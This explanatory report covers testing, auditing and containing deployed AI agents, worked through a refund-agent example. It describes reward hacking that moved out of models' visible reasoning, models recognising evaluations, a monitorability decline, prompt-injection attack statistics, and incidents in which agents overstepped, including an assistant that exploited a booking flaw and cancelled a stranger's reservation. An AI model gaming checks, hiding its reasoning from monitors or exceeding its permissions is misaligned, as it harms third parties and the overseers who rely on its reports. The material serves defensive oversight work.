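An early result showed that a good score can quickly go out of date when attackers develop new methods. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model.

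CAISI also took five malicious tasks and repeated each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program, so the average is a poor measure of the likely damage, and a deployer needs the success rate for each task.

More recent models have resisted attacks better, but none has been immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Every model failed at least once, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

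An attack generally counted as successful only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a hidden instruction led an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary, which would have looked normal to the user. A program checked for most of the harmful actions, and a language model judged whether the reply concealed them.

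The 0.5% and 81% figures aren't comparable, because the competition's rate includes every failed draft of an attack, while CAISI measured finished attacks. A rate of 0.5% can still be a problem for an agent that reads messages from anyone. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. But contestants could see the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't do.

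More capable models weren't consistently safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but not the reverse. A shop that switches its agent to a cheaper model could therefore become vulnerable to existing attacks.

The organisers planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios because fixed security tests go out of date quickly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that they had run it several more times by August 2026, and also describes a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents in their production software. Results from production software are closer to what a deployer needs to know. The shop should attack its own agent with the payment limits and other checks switched on, then measure how much money an attacker could move.

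### Tests for different levels of autonomy

A test that suits an agent under close supervision may miss the main danger of one that works alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written profile for each deployed agent, stating how autonomous it is, where it works, which actions it may take and what controls surround it. Testers then try to show that the profile is wrong. The table applies three of the draft's levels of autonomy to the shop.

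| The agent's freedom | In the refund case | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every material action | Staff approve each refund | Whether staff catch planted errors, and how often they edit or reject a request |
| The agent does the whole task but asks for help when uncertain or at set triggers | The agent pays up to £100 and passes larger refunds to staff | Whether it asks at the right moments, and how long staff need to take over competently |
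| The agent acts alone within fixed limits | The agent pays up to £100, and software rejects anything larger | Whether the software blocks every forbidden action, and whether the agent stops safely when it can't continue |

The level depends on what happens in practice. If the logs show that staff approve everything without thinking, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as one that does the whole task itself, whatever its settings. Reviewers approved many unsafe requests in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan, so quite a few supposedly supervised agents might move up a level.

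The proposal also sets minimum results that an agent must meet however good its average is. The refund agent fails if testers can get it to pay a stranger, even if it handles 99.9% of requests correctly. The scheme is still a working draft, and its value will depend on whether companies publish profiles that outsiders can check.

### Independent validation in banking

Developers tend to test for the problems they already thought of, and they often want the launch to go ahead. Hsu and colleagues therefore label the evidence behind each profile by whether the company only described its agent, tested it, or had an independent assessor test it.

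Banks have much longer experience of separating building from checking. They use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, and a mistake can affect thousands of loans. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on such models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get changes made.

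Validators need the authority to delay a launch as much as they need independence. Without that authority, a validator who finds a serious fault can only report it. The regulators also tell banks to watch for conflicting incentives between the people who develop a model and those who validate it, although they care more about the quality of the review than about where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

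Reviewers validate a model by examining whether its design and assumptions make sense, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and continuing to check its performance in use. They normally finish the initial validation before first use. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, the regulators suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely. A bank should also validate a model it buys, even if the supplier won't reveal the code.

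In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI from this guidance because it is new and changing rapidly. They leave each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. The guidance is non-binding, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

Suppose a bank's lending agent gets a credit score from an ordinary statistical model and then decides which documents to request and what to tell the applicant. Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent that acts on the score. Hsu and colleagues argue that this leaves banks unsure what supervisors expect. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including agents, so the gap may be temporary.

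A bank could reasonably apply the same principles to agents anyway, since "effective challenge" doesn't depend on the technology. It would have to change the tests, because comparing a forecast with an outcome won't show whether an agent used the wrong tool. Strict payment limits don't replace validation. Gong and colleagues treat the two as separate duties, since their control software can stop an unauthorised payment but can't establish that the model is fit for the job.

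### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to one version of an agent. Hsu and colleagues identify that version by its model, surrounding software, tools, credentials, operating environment and owner at a particular time. If the shop connects its refund agent to a new stock database, the earlier results no longer describe the agent customers are using.

IMDA's triggers for a review include new models and tools, changes in the business, unusual behaviour and new legal requirements. Hsu and colleagues propose that each profile list in advance which changes cancel it and which require repeating only some tests. Adding a more dangerous type of action or removing an important control would normally cancel the profile.

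An agent can change without the deployer doing anything. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that had tested an agent on the old model could have ended up running it on the new one. Deployers can reduce this risk by using a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and by having the supplier give notice before withdrawing it.

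An agent's reliability can also depend on its settings. When Kelly and colleagues lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort from its highest setting to low, the share of question families it got right on all 16 tries fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon's share barely changed. A manager who lowers the setting to save money can't know in advance whether reliability will fall this much or stay about the same.

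Retesting usually means running a fixed set of cases on the old and new versions and comparing the results. This catches large faults with little effort but often misses small ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, the shop would need about 2,300 independent cases for each version. With 100 cases, the new version could easily look better by luck. It therefore makes sense to test the most harmful failures directly, such as by attempting a £101 payment after every change, and to release the new version to a small share of customers first.

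Testing also has to continue when nobody has knowingly changed anything, because customers may start asking about a new product or attackers may find a new trick. The shop could have staff review a random sample of last week's refund requests, make their own decisions without seeing the agent's, and count the disagreements. This depends on good records of what the agent did.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

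All these tests rely on an agent behaving the same way in testing as it does once deployed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that it may not, because agents can change their behaviour during an evaluation.

Models can often recognise a test when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from 413 evaluations and 333 real uses and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

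A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, and may not act differently if it does. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, and an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

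The bias could go in either direction. A model might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it concludes that simulated actions harm nobody.

If an agent recognises that it is being tested, the effect on the result depends on the test. An agent that can't read a blurred receipt still won't be able to read it, although it might take more care. The effect can be much greater when the test is whether an agent will follow a rule that it could break. Tests of limits outside the model are the least affected, since software that rejects a £101 payment does so whether or not the model recognises the test.

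Deployers can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by building them from real past cases, with the typing errors and irrelevant details left in. They can also compare error rates in testing and live use. If the refund agent makes errors in 0.5% of test cases but 2% of sampled live cases, the test was a poor guide to live performance, whether because the agent recognised it or because the cases were too easy.

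## What must be recorded so that an agent can be audited?

If a customer complains about a refund, the shop has to find out what its agent did and why the system allowed it. Beyond the agent's email and the bank statement, an auditor needs a record of who asked for the payment, which version of the agent made it, what the agent had read, which tool it called and with what input, which rule or person allowed the call, and what the call changed.

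### A record of one payment

A record of a £45 refund for the kettle might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and run | 3 December 2026, 10:42:07; run 7731, step 4 |
| Who asked | Customer 20914, through the website's chat |
| Agent | Refund agent, version 14; model version and settings; instructions, version 9 |
| What it read | The customer's message; order 48213; refund policy, version 6 |
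| Tool and input | Payment service: refund £45.00 on order 48213 to the original card |
| What allowed it | Payment rule, version 4: bought 21 days ago (limit 30), amount under £100; no human approval needed |
| What changed | Payment service confirmed the refund, reference PX-5520; amount still refundable on the order fell from £45 to £0 |
| Seal | Fingerprint of the previous record; digital signature |

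The version numbers matter because the shop may change its policy before an audit. An auditor who read January's policy could wrongly conclude that a December refund broke the rules. The record can point to stored copies of the policy and the message, as long as nobody can alter them.

Recording who made each request helps to expose a confused deputy. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, if the logs had recorded both the trusted agent and the compromised tool behind each request, investigators could have started with the tool.

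The shop should log blocked and failed actions too. If the software holds a £140 refund for approval and the agent then makes two payments of £70, the auditor needs the record of the held request to see that the agent got round the limit.

### Five requirements for an audit

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues distinguish auditing, which is reconstructing and judging what an agent did, from auditability, which is whether the system keeps enough trustworthy evidence to do so. An audit should end in a verdict with five parts, each of which depends on a different property of the records.

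| Requirement | The auditor's question | How the shop's log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows a call to the payment service but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits the £140 request that came before the two payments |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It omits the purchase date |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It names the agent but not the supplier's component that prompted it |
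| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An engineer can edit it without leaving a trace |

On policy checkability, Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor checks a rule $\pi$ against a log $L$:

$$\pi(L) \in \{\text{comply},\ \text{violate},\ \bot\}$$

The symbol $\bot$ means the log can't show whether the agent followed the rule. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, the result is always $\bot$, however many events the log holds. For example, 10,000 intact refund records without purchase dates can't show whether the agent respected the 30-day limit. So the shop should list its rules and work out which fields each one needs before it designs the log.

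This only works for rules that a program can check, such as "payments above £100 need approval". A person would have to judge whether an agent had followed a rule like "don't reveal anything that could identify the customer". Nian and colleagues also give no guidance on how complete a log needs to be.

The paper supports its case with three sets of tests. In the first, a program scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. These are security faults rather than missing records, so they are only indirect evidence that agents are hard to audit. In the second, the Aegis firewall test, the software also produced a signed record of each tool call. Those records identified the immediate caller, but not always the chain of agents or people behind it.

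In the third set, the researchers tried to identify which agent had written what without using logs. They embedded a faint statistical pattern in the text that each of four to six cooperating agents wrote. Using these patterns, they identified the right agent for 82% to 87% of the text, but for only 22% to 24% in a harder test that removed every agent identifier, which is far too low to justify blaming anyone. The method also can't show whether an action broke a rule, so it is a last resort when logs are lost.

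Nian and colleagues developed all three tools themselves and haven't yet fully audited a deployed agent. The tests show that parts of the scheme are feasible. It is still unclear whether an auditor could reach a sound verdict on a real company's agent at reasonable cost.

### Protecting the log

A log is little use if the people or software under investigation can change it. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different one. The software calculates the fingerprint $h_i$ of each record $r_i$ together with the fingerprint before it:

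$$h_i = H(r_i \,\Vert\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ joins two pieces of data. If someone later changes £45 to £450 in one record, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next record, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole log can still alter a record and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the most recent records and leave a shorter but valid chain. Digital signatures help against alteration if the forger doesn't have the signing key. To detect deletion, the shop can send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every hour, so that a shortened log no longer matches.

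Nian and colleagues grade logs from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, anyone can change an entry unnoticed. Level 1 logs accept only additions, level 2 logs use a hash chain, and level 3 logs have signatures that let an outsider check the log without relying on the original system. Even at level 3, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the record since the software signed it, so a record that was wrong when signed would still pass the check.

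Tamper-evident records can still be deleted. In the security agencies' scenario, for example, the update agent deleted the firewall logs. The shop should have its control software, not the agent, write the records and keep them in a separate account for which the agent has no credentials. That account should allow new records but block edits and deletions until a set date. The engineers who run the agent shouldn't administer the account, since an audit may be about their mistakes.

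### Checking the log against other systems

An agent can report a payment that never went through. The shop's own log is better evidence, but it only covers actions that passed through the logging software. Accountants normally handle this kind of problem by comparing records kept by different parties. The shop can match its log against the payment company's records, using the reference number on each refund.

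| What the comparison shows | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| The refund is in both, with the same amount | The payment happened as logged, though it may still have broken the policy |
| The refund is only in the shop's log | The payment failed or timed out, and the agent may have told the customer otherwise |
| The refund is only in the payment company's records | Someone issued it by hand, or something used the credentials by another route |
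| The amounts differ | A fault in the software, or a changed request or record |

A refund that appears only in the payment company's records is the most worrying result, because it may mean that the agent acted outside the monitored boundary. An agent that finds a stray access token, as the one at PocketOS did, may be able to reach a system by a route the deployer never thought to log. Agents that operate a computer through its screen create a similar gap, because the log may show where the agent clicked but not that the click submitted a form. The best evidence of such actions is usually in the system that received them.

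Checking an agent's report against another system's records is only as reliable as those records. If the agent uses an employee's password, the payment company will have recorded the employee rather than the agent. Agreement between the order database and the agent's report proves very little if the agent can edit that database.

### Log volume, personal data and reruns

Keeping everything quickly gets expensive, partly because the software typically sends the model the whole history of the task at each step. If each step adds one unit of text and the log stores the full input every time, a task of $n$ steps takes up $n(n+1)/2$ units of storage. A 50-step task takes 1,275 units, against 50 if the log stores only the new text. The log can store the new text with a fingerprint of the full input, so that an auditor can rebuild the input and check it against the fingerprint. This assumes that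 the software leaves the history unchanged, so the log also needs to record when the software shortens or summarises it.

Personal data is a harder problem, because data protection law, including the GDPR, requires organisations to keep no more of it than they need. A full record of a refund may contain a name, an address and whatever the customer wrote, perhaps about an injury the kettle caused. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but they don't establish which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit.

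Deleting a record from a hash-chained log breaks the chain. The shop can avoid this by storing the customer's message separately and putting only its fingerprint in the log. When the shop has to erase the message, it deletes the stored text and the chain stays intact. The shop should compute the fingerprint from the message and a random secret, and delete the secret along with the text. Otherwise someone could test guesses against the fingerprint, which is easy for something as short as a phone number. After the erasure, the auditor can no longer read the message but can still see that the agent received one, and when.

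An auditor also can't count on repeating what the agent did, because a model may produce a different plan from the same input, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version the shop was using. The log therefore has to include the model's outputs as well as its inputs. Reruns can still help show how common a fault is. If the agent pays the wrong amount in 30 of 100 reruns, the fault is common and the shop should look for other wrong payments. If all 100 are correct, the original error may still be real, since 100 reruns can easily miss a rare fault.

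### Is an agent's written reasoning good evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can be very helpful to an auditor. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reports using one language model to read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, on programming tasks. This could catch far more cheating than watching the agent's actions and outputs alone, even though the monitoring model was weaker than o3-mini. In the Singapore trial with Google, testers used the logged reasoning to find out why an agent had put irrelevant personal details in a form.

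A model's written reasoning can be plausible and still leave out what actually determined the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old now, and rates for current ones may differ a lot.

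Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. According to further details from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. An auditor who searched only the reasoning would have seen fewer signs of cheating while the behaviour got worse.

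The run was small and wasn't part of any production model's training. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Training may distort an agent's reasoning even when nobody grades that reasoning. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that is rewarded for finishing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. If breaking a rule earns more reward on average, after penalties, training can favour reasoning that justifies breaking it. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

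The evidence available for audits may also be getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute tests new models before release for properties that make agents easy to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One possible cause is that models do more of their work without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring.

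Keeping the agent's reasoning is sensible, but auditors should treat it as a lead. If the refund agent wrote that it would split a payment to avoid the £100 limit, an auditor should look at the payments straight away. If it wrote that it had checked the date, the auditor should look for the call to the order database. Without a matching tool call, even a tidy explanation is very weak evidence. Some suppliers provide only a summary of the reasoning, which is even weaker evidence than the full reasoning.

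Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. How serious this is depends on what the auditor has to prove. An auditor can check whether a refund followed the policy using the date, the amount and the order, all of which other systems record. But proving that a lender's agent refused someone a loan because of their ethnicity requires showing why it made that decision. The auditor could still rerun the application many times with only the applicant's ethnicity changed and compare the decisions, which is better evidence than the agent's own account.

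### Monitoring, internal audit and outside audit

Different people use an agent's records for monitoring and for auditing. Monitoring happens while the agent is working, and its purposes include detecting mistakes and attempts at unauthorised actions in time to trigger safeguards or human review (UK AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). An audit is slower and covers more, including whether the monitoring worked. In AI safety research, "audit" can also mean checking a model for worrying behaviour before release, as in *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, but that would count as validation here.

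| | Continuous monitoring | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Software, and the staff who run the agent | Employees who neither built nor run the agent | A separate organisation |
| When | While the agent runs | At intervals, or after a serious error | At intervals, or when a contract or regulator requires it |
| In the refund case | Has the agent paid out far more than usual this hour? | Did last quarter's refunds follow the policy, and did anyone act on the alerts? | Does the evidence support what the shop tells its bank about the agent? |
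| Main weakness | Misses problems that nobody told it to look for | Managers control the auditors' budget and careers | The shop pays the auditor and decides what to show |

Auditors rarely have time to examine every action, so they usually take a sample. A random sample of 300 refunds will very probably include an error if 1% of refunds are wrong, but the chance falls to about 26% if only 0.1% are. Random samples are good for estimating how common errors are but poor for finding rare ones. Auditors should therefore also take a second sample of actions that are more likely to be wrong, such as refunds just under £100 or several payments to the same customer in a day.

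### Auditing a company and auditing an agent

The largest AI developers in the United States have agreed that, by 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September and agreed on dates with the White House's AI task force on 3 December.

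The companies are also to publish a roadmap of technical safety controls in areas including cyber security and biosecurity by the end of December, and to set minimum internal controls by the end of January, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 in *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). Board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

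The accord is not binding, and Faisal notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, whether they can report bad news without losing the contract, and what standard they judge the companies against. The deadline for the minimum controls is a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may begin without an agreed standard.

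Even a thorough audit of a developer would reveal little about the shop's refund agent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists risks such an audit might cover. Some concern the model, such as dangerous capabilities and whether the company's safety tests are valid. Others concern the company's systems, including access controls, logging and protection of model files. The rest concern its governance, such as board oversight and release decisions.

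None of that shows whether the shop gave its agent the right refund policy or enforced the £100 limit. An auditor has to examine the agent's particular combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions, along with records of what it did. Conversely, a year of correct refunds wouldn't show whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

The two kinds of audit are connected because the shop depends on its supplier. The shop can't see for itself whether the supplier changed the model without notice, or how long it keeps customers' messages. An auditor inside the supplier could check both, and the shop could ask for the findings before it renews the contract.

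## What limits the damage when an agent goes wrong?

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay the same customers repeatedly. An audit will explain what happened, but only after the money has gone. The shop's loss depends on what the agent can access, how soon the payments stop and how many of them staff can recover. The shop has to prepare for all three before a fault occurs.

### Isolation and limits

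An isolated agent can reach only a few systems. IMDA recommends self-contained environments with limited network and data access, especially for risky work such as running code. The refund agent needs the order database, the payment service and email. If the network blocks every other connection, a fault in the agent can't damage the shop's payroll.

Isolation can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A deployer can check for this mistake before each run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

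Isolation also does nothing about harm that an agent causes through the systems it needs. For those, the deployer can limit how often the agent acts and how much it spends. Take a large retailer whose agent can make up to 20 payments a minute, with a cap of £50 on each. If a fault starts and the payments stop only when staff notice it 30 minutes later, the retailer could lose, in pounds,

$$20 \times 50 \times 30 = 30{,}000$$

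The £50 cap looks cautious, but the loss can still grow by £1,000 a minute. If the retailer also sets a total limit of £5,000, the agent reaches it after five minutes and 100 payments. The software refuses the next payment, and the loss stays at £5,000 whether staff notice the fault after half an hour or after a weekend. In general, the largest possible loss is

$$L = \min(r\,v\,t,\ C)$$

where $r$ is the number of payments a minute, $v$ the cap on each, $t$ the minutes until the payments stop and $C$ the total limit.

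A lower rate limit helps, but it doesn't replace the total limit. At two payments a minute, the retailer would lose at most £3,000 in half an hour, but a fault that ran unnoticed for ten hours overnight could cost £60,000. Rate limits also slow an agent that gets stuck repeating a step, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend them to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt attacks.

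The total limit has to cover every copy of the agent, because ten copies with separate limits could lose £50,000. The software also has to reserve the money before it sends each payment. Otherwise two payments could pass the check at the same moment and together exceed the limit.

Legitimate refunds use up the limit too. If the retailer normally makes 48 refunds an hour, averaging £20, a £5,000 limit lasts about five hours before a person has to renew it. Someone who renews it without looking at the recent payments puts another £5,000 at risk. Predictable work allows a tighter limit, such as the transfer ceiling of base salary plus a margin on Terminal 3's payroll agent.

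### Noticing the fault

Software can detect some faults much faster than staff can. The retailer averages 48 refunds an hour, or four every five minutes. If customers' requests arrive independently, twelve or more refunds would occur by chance in about one five-minute period in 1,100, or roughly twice a week. Software that paused payments at the twelfth refund within five minutes would stop a fault running at full speed after about 36 seconds, with around £600 lost.

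A product recall would also trigger this pause, because many customers would ask for refunds at once. More seriously, the rule would miss an agent that paid the wrong people at the normal rate. The retailer can find that fault only by comparing payments with orders, which takes longer, so it still needs the total limit.

IMDA suggests alerts for unauthorised access attempts and repeated failed tool calls. An alert is enough if someone has time to respond, but nobody did at PocketOS, where only an automatic block could have worked.

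Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions during the company's own tests. It looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. If it finds one, it stops the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

An automatic stop can also be simple. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, has an agent that answers security questionnaires and revises its answers after automatic checks. If an answer still fails after three rounds, the software ends the run.

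### Stopping the model, stopping the tools and undoing the effects

To switch an agent off, staff may need to take three separate actions, each of which leaves something behind.

| What staff do | What it achieves | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | No new plans or tool calls | Payments waiting in a queue; scheduled jobs; credentials that still work |
| Block the tools | No further effects through those tools | A model that may try another route; payments the bank has already accepted |
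| Reverse the effects | Recovers some money or data | Emails that customers have read; data that someone has copied; the original fault |

Summer Yue stopped the agent from deleting more of her inbox by switching off her computer, but this couldn't restore the messages it had already deleted. If an agent runs on a supplier's servers, switching off the user's computer may not stop it.

Staff should normally block the refund agent's payment tool first. The control software can do this immediately, whatever the model is doing. Telling the agent in the chat to stop is much less reliable. Staff can leave the agent's read-only access in place for a few minutes if they need it to see which cases were in progress.

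### Half-finished work

Stopping an agent midway can cause harm. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer, marks the order as refunded, and then emails the customer. If staff stop it just after the payment, the order still looks eligible for a refund and the customer has heard nothing. The customer asks again, and staff pay a second time. Stopping other agents can do more damage. An agent that takes a server offline to install a security update, for example, may leave it offline if stopped halfway.

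Engineers have several ways to handle a task that stops partway. Within one database, they can group changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. This rarely works across organisations, because the shop can't include the bank's records in its own transaction. Instead, engineers can define a compensating action for each step, such as asking for the money back if later steps fail. They can also give each refund a unique reference, so that the payment service can detect a repeated request and avoid paying twice.

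The shop also needs two kinds of stop. In an ordinary stop, the agent finishes its current refund and takes no new ones. In an emergency stop, the software halts the agent immediately, even partway through a refund. The emergency stop is better when letting the agent run for a few more seconds would do more harm than leaving a refund half-finished, such as when an attacker is directing the payments.

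After either kind, someone has to find the unfinished cases. Gong and colleagues built a prototype for financial agents that treats a transaction as complete only once the service has arrived and the records match. It kept the transaction open in all four synthetic test cases where the agent paid but the service never arrived. It also recorded how long the problem had lasted, when to escalate it and who could write off the loss.

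The shop could keep interrupted refunds on a similar list until somebody checks them against the payment company's records. Restarting the agent without this check is risky, because a refund that appeared to time out may have gone through.

### What should happen when a check is unavailable?

Sometimes the agent works properly but one of its checks doesn't. A system fails closed if it takes no action when it can't complete a check. Gong and colleagues recommend this for financial agents whenever they can't verify a material fact, such as the current policy or a required approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want agents to stop by default in uncertain situations and pass the matter to a person.

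Failing closed makes the agent less available, because an outage in any one check stops the work. Suppose each refund depends on three services that fail independently and are each available 99.9% of the time. All three are available together about 99.7% of the time, so the agent can't pay refunds for roughly 26 hours a year. With one service, the agent would be unable to pay them for about nine hours. A shop can accept either figure, since most customers can wait a day for a refund on a kettle.

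A system that fails open goes ahead without the check. This makes sense where a delay would do more harm than a mistake. For example, an agent at a gas company might forward leak reports to emergency engineers after a filter removes spam. If the filter breaks, the agent should forward everything, because a few wasted visits are far better than a missed leak.

Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on the action, so one agent may need both policies. The gas company's agent should keep forwarding leak reports during an outage but shouldn't pay compensation claims unchecked. If payments fail open, an attacker who can crash the check can get unchecked payments. Failing closed limits that attacker to interrupting the service, which is usually easier to repair.

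There is often an option between full operation and shutdown. The security agencies recommend graceful degradation, in which an agent keeps some of its functions when others fail. The refund agent could still look up orders and answer questions while staff make the payments. Gong and colleagues advise firms to document this manual process before an outage, including who can authorise payments, what evidence to keep and how to reconcile the records afterwards. Otherwise, staff under pressure may improvise ways around the controls.

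A manual fallback also needs people who can still do the work, so IMDA treats the loss of staff's skills as a threat to business continuity. If nobody at the shop has handled a refund by hand for a year, staff may no longer know how when the fallback is needed.

### Withdrawing credentials and restoring an earlier state

Once the payments have stopped, staff should withdraw the agent's credentials. If the agent gets a new credential for each payment and each one lasts a minute, staff can simply stop issuing them, and the agent's access will end within a minute. A long-lived key takes more work to revoke because staff have to find every service that accepts it. Revoking it will also stop any other programs that share it.

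If an attacker may have controlled the agent, staff also need to replace every password and key the agent could read. At PocketOS, replacing only the agent's own credentials would have left the stray token working.

Next, staff have to restore the agent and the data separately. The security agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return it to known good behaviour. For the refund agent, that means keeping earlier versions of its instructions, tools, settings and memory, and using the earlier model version if the supplier still offers it. Restoring the old instructions won't remove a malicious line that has got into the agent's notes on earlier complaints.

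Restoring a backup can erase good data along with bad. Suppose the shop backs up its orders at 2 a.m., the agent corrupts some of them at 10 a.m. and staff discover this at noon. Restoring the whole database would erase ten hours of genuine orders. It is better to use the log to find each record the agent changed, put back the earlier value, and have a person review any record that someone has changed since. The shop still needs the full backup in case the damage is too widespread for this. The agent's credentials must not give access to the backup, and staff should practise restoring it, since an untested backup may not work.

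### The gym-booking incident

Some effects can't be undone from any backup that the agent's user controls. In August 2026, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw and used it to book classes months beyond the gym's normal limit. When the man later asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

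The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it. It calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user meant.

Spending and rate limits would not have prevented the harm, since the agent needed only one free action. Blocking outside websites would have prevented it, but would also have prevented the booking. The most useful control would have been for the gym's system to check that every cancellation request came from the person who held the place. The gym could also have kept cancelled entries for a few days with their original positions, so that staff could put the customer back.

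The assistant's developer could have required a person's approval before any action that affected another customer. It could also have blocked actions that the agent couldn't undo. An agent that can cancel a place may not be able to restore it, so the software should check this before the agent acts.

The bookings beyond the normal limit were already a sign that the assistant would exploit flaws in the system. If the user or developer had treated them as a fault and withdrawn the assistant's access then, it couldn't have removed the stranger. After the removal, the practical remedy was to tell the gym, whose staff were most likely to be able to repair the list.

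### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions that Claude models had taken on outside systems. These arose during the company's evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

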